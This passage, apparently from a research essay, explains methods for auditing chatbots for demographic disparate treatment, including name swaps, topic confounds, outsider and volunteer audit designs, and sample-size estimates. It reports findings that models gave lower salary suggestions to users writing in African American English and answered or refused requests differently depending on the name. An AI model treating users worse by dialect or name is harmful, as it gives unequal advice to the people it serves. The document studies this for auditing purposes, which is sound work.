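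PRISM conversations average 3.4 turns, so these results don't rule out better guesses about identity from long chat histories like those Zaman and Garimella studied. But they make it unlikely that reliable guesses explain most of the variation in advice after a short conversation.

Recognising a person's group and acting on that information can also depend on different parts of a model. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) found that switching off selected internal features in Gemma 2 9B reduced the model's race and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising the demographics associated with names.

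In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) asked five models to recommend five films after neutral chats and after otherwise similar chats that contained cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, an African American holiday. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with white users had no significant effect on any. The more a cue changed a model's internal activity, the more the recommendations tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. In tests on three of the models, removing that internal change could suppress the effect on recommendations.

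This is good evidence that the internal change helps cause the different recommendations, but weaker evidence that the model has inferred the user's race. After a conversation about Kwanzaa, a model might suggest films about Black families simply because they are related to that topic.

### Topic as a stand-in for group

Neplenbroek and colleagues also repeated Kearney and colleagues' experiment with three different models and a second collection of conversations, the Community Alignment Dataset. They asked each model 50 salary questions after every conversation and averaged its answers. Where groups differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest group was $360 on average and never more than $571. The average suggestion differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

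These figures are not quite comparable, because one is a difference between averages and the other is a difference between extremes. For a better comparison, the table shows how much Gemma 3 12B's salary suggestions differed on average between two PRISM users.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

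Discussing a different topic added $173 to $184 to the difference between two users' suggestions, while belonging to a different group added only $3 to $14. These numbers exaggerate the contrast, because suggestions vary so much for other reasons that a modest gap between groups barely changes the difference between two individuals. If the suggestions follow a bell curve, a $260 gap between two groups' averages would add about $14, and a gap of about $930 between two topics' averages would add about $180. When the averages are compared, topic still matters more than group, but by a factor of about four rather than 13.

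When the researchers used many features of each conversation to predict the advice, topic was generally the strongest predictor. Llama suggested higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job searches. Other patterns were harder to explain, such as models being more likely to tell users to see a doctor after discussing pets. In the Community Alignment Dataset, about three-quarters of the conversations opened with a preset question that participants received at random, so the topic itself probably affected the advice and did not only reflect the kind of person who chose it.

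The topic of a conversation can create gaps between groups even if the model never infers anyone's group. Younger people in PRISM discussed job searches more often. If, for example, 30% of younger users and 10% of older ones have been discussing a job search, and doing so lowers the salary the model suggests by $1,000, the suggestions to younger users will be $200 lower on average.

It is less clear how much of the actual gaps can be explained by topic. Adding topic to the analysis reduced the influence of demographic characteristics by about 14%, so most of their influence remained. That figure may be too low, since it includes the dataset in which most topics were random and so could not reflect the user's group. PRISM's 22 topic categories are also broad, so "travel" could mean a hostel or a luxury resort.

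### Which findings count as disparate treatment?

These studies provide evidence about three claims: that a model infers a user's group, that it responds to features common in a group, and that groups receive different answers. Whether any of these amounts to disparate treatment depends on the definition. The causal definition used so far for chatbots counts the effect of a group signal on the response. A narrower definition, close to Greiner and Rubin's account of perceived race, would count only the effect of the group the model infers. The legal definition requires intentional discrimination.

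| Finding | Effect of a group signal | Effect of an inferred group | Intentional discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model infers the group but gives the same answer | No | No | No |
| The model infers the group from a cue, and this changes the answer | Yes | Yes | Only with evidence of intent |
| The model responds to a name or dialect without inferring the group | Yes | No | Only with evidence of intent |
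| The model responds to a topic that is more common in one group | Usually not | No | Only with evidence of intent |
| Groups receive different answers, for unknown reasons | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

If OLMo's labels are a good guide to what it inferred, its salary advice belongs in the third row. A user who writes in African American English would be right to object to an 8% lower figure, whether or not the model had classified them as Black. Only the causal definition covers this case, which is a good reason to prefer it over the narrower one when auditing a chatbot.

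The legal definition is harder to apply because, if a model learned its response to a dialect from its training text, it is unclear whose intent would count. The case would be much clearer if an operator instructed its chatbot to suggest lower salaries to people who write in African American English.

A conversation's topic is hard to classify as a group signal because almost any topic is more common in some groups than in others. If every such topic counted, every gap between groups would be disparate treatment, and distinguishing it from disparate impact would be useless. A more practical test is whether people generally see the feature as a sign of group membership, as they do with many names and dialects. A mention of Kwanzaa would probably pass this test, but a question about cheap flights would not. Suggesting a lower salary because someone asked about cheap flights is still bad advice,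 and it does more harm to groups that ask about them more often.

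## Can name swaps estimate disparate treatment without logging identity?

A name swap can measure disparate treatment without anyone recording users' race or sex, provided that five premises hold:

1. The auditor chooses the names, so nobody needs to know the real users' groups.
2. The name reaches the model as it would in ordinary use.
3. Only the name differs between the versions of a request.
4. The requests represent what people ask the chatbot.
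5. The outcome reflects how well the chatbot treats the user.

If all five are true, the auditor has identified

Δ = E[Y(x, a)] − E[Y(x, b)]

where x is a random request from the people who use the chatbot, a and b are random names from the lists for groups A and B, and Y is the outcome. This is the average effect of having a name from one list instead of the other, for one version of one chatbot. It counts as disparate treatment in the causal sense used here as long as people generally see the names as signs of group membership. It is not the gap between the groups.

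An auditor can show that the name caused the difference just by choosing the names and keeping everything else fixed. Applying the result to ordinary users also requires realistic delivery and realistic requests, and calling the difference worse treatment requires a suitable outcome.

### Objections to the premises

#### The auditor chooses the names

Name swaps measure how a chatbot responds to a name, which can differ from the average gap between Black and white users because many Black Americans don't have distinctively Black names. Suppose a chatbot suggests $1,000 less to anyone with such a name, and 30% of Black users and 2% of white users have one. The chatbot's response to names would then create an average gap of 0.28 × $1,000, or $280, between Black and white users, but an audit that swapped Lakisha for Emily would measure a gap of $1,000.

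Both figures are correct, and a user called Lakisha has grounds to complain about the $1,000 regardless of how many Black users have names like hers. But the auditor should describe the result as an effect on users with these names, not on Black users in general. Not knowing the race of the person who wrote the original request doesn't bias the comparison, because each request appears under both names.

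#### The name reaches the model as it would in use

Outside researchers usually test models through an API, which lets software send requests directly to the model. Ordinary users go through a chat page, where the company adds its own instructions and features. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions by both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

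The two routes also gave different results on BBQ, a test of social bias. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.3 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but 3.1 points lower through the chat page. The researchers tried to imitate the chat page by adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' instructions, but the average absolute difference in accuracy between the routes only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4.

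These results don't show that name effects differ between the routes, because the study didn't swap names. If the chat page makes answers worse by the same amount for Emily and Lakisha, the difference between them stays the same. The researchers also couldn't confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model. OpenAI's study provides more direct evidence. Its stereotype scores were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's Memory as when it came from custom instructions. The best reply is therefore to deliver the name through the product's own features, which an operator can do easily but an outsider may not be able to do.

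#### Only the name differs

Changing only the stored name can change what the request means. Suppose a user writes, "I'm 20 weeks pregnant. Should I mention it before I accept the job?" If the stored name is Anthony, the chatbot might assume he is asking for his wife, or someone else is using his account. Its answer may then differ because the name clashes with the message, and few real users would send that combination. A pasted résumé headed "Emily Walsh" causes the same problem when the stored name is Lakisha.

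Eloundou and colleagues avoided the most obvious clashes by removing messages that revealed the user's name, gender or race. These were a tiny fraction of the total, so removing them can't have changed the overall average much, but it could matter more for a particular topic. For example, an auditor who deletes every message that mentions a pregnancy can't find out how the chatbot treats pregnant users.

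This filter would miss subtler clashes. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of whether language models guess a user's demographics from questions that contain no explicit sign of them, provides evidence that such guesses can affect later answers. If a model guesses that a question about engine repair comes from a man, the name Ashley may affect its answer less than it would for a more neutral question.

An auditor could keep the messages whose details clash with the new name and report them separately, or use only names that fit the details. Changing the details along with the name would also remove the clash, but the audit would then measure their combined effect. Most requests contain few personal details, so the objection about clashes is weak for them.

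#### The requests represent what people ask

Requests that auditors invent can be very unlike real ones. Eloundou and colleagues mixed 18,900 prompts from a public set of decision tasks, such as approving loans, with 18,900 random ChatGPT messages. A program that grouped the texts into two clusters by meaning told the decision prompts from the ChatGPT messages with at least 99.7% accuracy on each of ten runs. The decision prompts covered only 70 scenarios, which probably made them easier to tell apart. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat audits of loan or hiring decisions as tests of everyday advice.

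Real requests from public collections are a better substitute. In the same analysis, public chats overlapped considerably with private ones, but that doesn't show that career questions, for example, are equally common in both.

A harder problem is that a replay covers only the first answer. The name's effect on the whole conversation may be smaller than its effect on that answer if Lakisha asks again after a vague reply, or larger if she gives up.

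#### The outcome reflects how well the chatbot treats the user

Eloundou and colleagues point out that a chatbot that never responded would have no name bias. More generally, a chatbot can treat users with different names equally by giving them all bad answers, so an auditor should report the quality of the answers as well as the difference between names.

A stereotype score can also leave out unequal refusals, which are an important harm. ChatGPT sometimes refused a request under one name and answered it under another by chance, and the model grader tended to rate the difference as a harmful stereotype. This noise would have made small effects very hard to detect, so the researchers removed refusals from the main analysis and compared refusal rates separately. The separate comparison is needed because a chatbot could refuse Lakisha more often than Emily and still have a perfect stereotype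 score.

The premise is safest for a suggested salary. For something like the tone of a story, the auditor can still identify the name's effect but needs a further argument to call it worse treatment.

So name swaps can estimate disparate treatment without logging identity, but only the part that the names cause. How much this leaves out depends on how much users differ in other ways.

### What a name swap leaves out

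A group gap in answers can come from the names, from other cues such as dialect and past conversations, or from differences in what the groups ask for. Let Y(n, c, r) be the average outcome when the names come from group n, the other cues from group c and the requests from group r. Then

gap = [Y(A, A, A) − Y(B, A, A)] + [Y(B, A, A) − Y(B, B, A)] + [Y(B, B, A) − Y(B, B, B)]

The three brackets are the name effect, the effect of other cues and the effect of different requests.

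For example, suppose a grader scores every answer from 0 to 100, and every user's name indicates their group. In chats where the chatbot has the user's name, the name lowers group B's scores by 0.2 points, other cues lower them by 1.5, and differences in what the groups ask lower them by 3.0. The gap is 4.7 points. Auditors could report any of the following figures:

| Method | Result | What it measures |
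|---|---|---|
| Name swap | 0.2 | The effect of the name when the chatbot has it |
| Name swap, averaged over all chats | 0.03 | The same effect if the chatbot has a name in 15% of chats |
| Comparison using users' true groups | 4.7 | The gap between the groups in chats with a name |
| Comparison using inferred groups | 2.82 | The same gap if labelling errors shrink it to 0.6 of its true size |

Each of these figures is correct for a different quantity. Lakisha loses 0.2 points because of her name, and the average loss over all chats is 0.03 points because most don't include a name. Labelling errors reduce the measured gap from 4.7 to 2.82 points, which is still correct for the groups as the auditor labelled them. It would be wrong to present 0.2 as the gap, or 2.82 as the amount by which the chatbot penalises a group. Over all chats, including those without a name, the true gap would be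 1.5 + 3.0 + 0.03, or 4.53 points.

A chatbot's operator may still be responsible for the largest part of the disparity. In the United States, sickle-cell disease mostly affects Black people. If a chatbot gives poor advice about the disease, Black users will receive worse answers on average, but a name swap will show no difference because the advice is equally poor whichever name is used.

#### Why the order can matter

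The size of each part can depend on whether the auditor changes the names or the other cues first. Suppose group B's names lower scores by 0.2 points when the other cues suggest group A, but by 0.8 when the other cues also suggest group B, perhaps because the name confirms what the dialect suggested. Either way, the names and the other cues together account for 1.7 points.

| Order | Name effect | Effect of other cues | Total |
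|---|---|---|---|
| Change the names first | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Change the other cues first | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Neither split is more correct. Three parts can be ordered in six ways, so an auditor should say which order they used. The effect of one signal probably depends on the others, since Eloundou and colleagues found the most gender stereotyping in comparisons between typically white names and the least between typically Asian ones.

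The interaction matters in practice. Swapping names on neutral requests would show a loss of 0.2, but real members of group B, whose names and other cues usually agree, would lose 0.8 because of their names.

### Harm that an average can hide

An average name effect of 0.2 points could mean that every answer is slightly worse. It could also mean that the name lowers scores by 4 points for career advice, which makes up 5% of requests, and has no effect on anything else, since 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. Someone asking for career advice would be far worse off in the second case.

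The average can also understate the effect on the group that suffers most. Suppose the two groups send equal numbers of requests, and career advice makes up 8% of group B's requests and 2% of group A's. The effect of the names on group B's own requests is

0.08 × 4 = 0.32 points

which is 60% more than the 0.2 that the auditor reports. In general,

effect on group B's requests = Σ (share of group B's requests that are of type t) × (name effect for type t)

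An auditor can estimate the name effect for each type of request without knowing anyone's group. Someone also has to find out what share of group B's requests falls into each type. A survey could supply those shares without labeling every account, but they would still be information about the group.

Without that information, the auditor can still calculate the worst case. If group B sends half of all requests, career advice can make up at most 10% of group B's requests, because only 5% of all requests are for career advice. The names could lower group B's average by at most 0.4 points. If group B sends only a tenth of all requests, career advice could make up half of them, and the loss could be up to 2 points. An average over everyone's requests can therefore hide much more harm to a small group than to a large one.

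The simplest precaution is to publish the effect for each type of request, but this helps only if the types are narrow enough. If the name matters for questions about returning to work after having a child but not for other career questions, a single figure for career advice will hide the effect again.

### Three audit designs

Researchers can test a chatbot from outside, the operator can replay private messages, or volunteers can share their own chats and demographics.

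| Design | What it identifies | What the auditor needs | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders run invented or public prompts | The effect of the names or other cues they vary, on those prompts | Access to the model or chat page | Low, though public chats can contain personal details |
| The operator replays private messages | The effect of names on real requests | Private messages and the product's own way of storing names | Software processes private messages, but nobody has to label users |
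| Volunteers state their demographics and donate chats | The gap between groups among the volunteers | Enough willing users from each group | High for each volunteer, but with consent |

Outsiders can publish their prompts, so anyone can check their work. For a test of names alone, private replay gives the best estimate of what users experience, but the public has to trust a company's account of its own product. Only the volunteer design can measure the whole gap.

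#### What volunteers can add

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used donated data to study the memories ChatGPT stores about people, and recorded the participants' demographics. Companies normally keep such data to themselves, but users can view their own stored memories and choose to share them.

Volunteers can also run tests from their own accounts. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, divided evenly among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each participant logged in, pasted 13 set questions into new chats and copied back the answers. Nine of the questions asked for recommendations, such as films, college majors or credit cards.

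The volunteers got much more varied answers than the same questions produced through the API. When the question was which companies the user might like, API runs recommended Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% for the volunteers. This is strong evidence that a test with no user history can misrepresent what people see. It is less clear how much of the variety came from what the chatbot knew about each person, since the chat page itself can change the answers. The survey also told ChatGPT users to make sure Memory was on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions, which may have made some accounts more personalised than usual. The paper reports how varied the answers were, but not the gaps between the four groups.

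Everyone pasted the same words, so this design leaves out differences in what people ask and how they write. Comparing the groups would give the combined effect of names and other stored information.

Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, 806 dropped out. Those who explained why said the chatbots were slow or that they didn't want to create or log into an account. These dropouts could bias an estimated gap. If the gap were 4 points among those who finished and zero among those who left, the true gap among everyone who started would be about 2 points.

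### How outsiders reach a deployed chatbot

An outsider who wants to test a chatbot with memory usually has to use the chat page. *FORGETMENOT*, an audit of privacy risks in five commercial AI agents, did so because the companies' APIs don't include long-term memory (*FORGETMENOT* (2026)). The researchers wrote software to operate the chat pages. Someone first had to log in to each invented account by hand and solve the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. The software could then open chats, send prompts and save the answers. The researchers had to adapt it to different products. For example, Replika, a companion chatbot, rejected text inserted all at once, so the software had to type one character at a time.

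This kind of audit is slow. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent no more than 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the companies' systems and triggering their defences. They also warn that terms of service may forbid automated browsing even for research, which could create legal problems for anyone who repeats their study. They turned off memory and other personalisation to make the comparison with the API fair, so their audit can't show how stored information affects answers.

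A chatbot's memory also complicates name swaps. The auditor must either use a separate account for each name or clear the memory between names and check that nothing remains. With 40 names per group, separate accounts would mean at least 80 logins by hand.

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) suggest that outsiders who can't query a chatbot with software and don't have time to do it by hand could build a copy from the same underlying model, instructions and safeguards, if they know what these are. The researchers consider Khanmigo, an educational chatbot, a good candidate because its underlying model is public and users may be able to extract its instructions. But Wang, Baumann and colleagues couldn't reproduce the behaviour of chat pages this way, so a result from a copy is weak evidence about the original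 until someone has compared the two.

Invented accounts also need believable histories. Auditors usually create these with software that follows fixed rules, which can make the accounts' behaviour predictable and limited. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes AI agents as more realistic users. This could help with long conversations, but in an audit of race or sex, an agent that pretends to be a Black woman may act out a language model's stereotypes of Black women. The auditor would then be measuring how the chatbot responds to those stereotypes.

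Wang, Ho and Koyejo recommend checking simulated users against real accounts. In their check, adding random public conversations to the prompt produced less varied recommendations than real accounts did, while adding an invented profile produced at least as much variety as real accounts, and often more. That variety doesn't show that the profiles are realistic, because the answers could vary for the wrong reasons. Wang, Ho and Koyejo also call on companies to explain how personalisation works and to give researchers anonymised profiles, or artificial ones that resemble real users.

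### A combined audit

A more complete audit would use name swaps to find small effects of names and a panel of volunteers to measure the rest of the gap. Neither method can easily replace the other. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points between users and 5 points between repeated runs of the same request. The table shows how large each part of the audit must be to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the earlier example.

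| Effect | Size, in points | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Names, by swapping | 0.2 | 9,800 requests, each run once under each name |
| Names, by comparing volunteers | 0.2 | 157,000 volunteers per group |
| Names and other cues together, by comparing volunteers | 1.7 | 2,200 volunteers per group |
| The whole gap, by comparing volunteers | 4.7 | 280 volunteers per group |

The swap is so much more efficient because it compares two answers to the same request, while the panel compares different people. These figures assume that the name has the same effect on every request and that each volunteer contributes one answer. Collecting more answers from each volunteer would reduce the number of volunteers needed. An outsider working at Wang, Baumann and colleagues' pace would need about 16 days to collect the 9,800 pairs.

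The audit could proceed as follows:

1. Before running anything, choose the outcomes and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Sample real requests if the operator takes part, or public ones if not, and sort them into narrow types.
3. Run each request under several names per group, delivered through the product's own memory where possible.
4. Measure the noise floor, and check that the analysis finds a planted disparity.
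5. Vary other cues together with the names, including dialect, past conversations and stated identity.
6. Recruit volunteers from each group. Have them ask a set of questions from their own accounts, and let those who are willing donate real chats.

The fifth step is the one that most existing audits leave out. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend crossing cues, which means testing every combination. With two kinds of name and two dialects there are four versions of each request, and the auditor can calculate the interaction:

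(name effect in group A's dialect) − (name effect in group B's dialect)

If this difference is close to zero, the separate effects add up and their order doesn't matter. In the earlier example it would be 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6 points. An auditor who tested names only in standard English would miss most of the harm. Abeliuk and colleagues also suggest crossing names with stated identity to find out whether stating it strengthens or weakens the effect of the name. Varying the dialect changes the wording, so someone who knows the dialect should check that both versions ask for the same thing.

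Volunteers should put the set questions in their own words, since pasting identical text would remove the cues in how they write. In the example, the chatbot's answers to the set questions would differ by 1.7 points between the groups, and its answers in the donated chats would differ by 4.7. Subtracting the name swap's 0.2 points from the 1.7 leaves 1.5 for the other cues. The remaining 3.0 points of the 4.7 gap come from what the groups ask. The subtraction works only if interactions between these factors are small and the volunteers resemble other users. A panel of 400 per group would also be too small to divide the gap reliably, though it is large enough to detect the whole gap.

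The donated chats would also show how often each group asks for career advice, medical advice and so on. The auditor could use those frequencies to reweight the name effects from the operator's logs and estimate the harm to each group, given its mix of requests. Only the volunteers would have to say which group they belong to.
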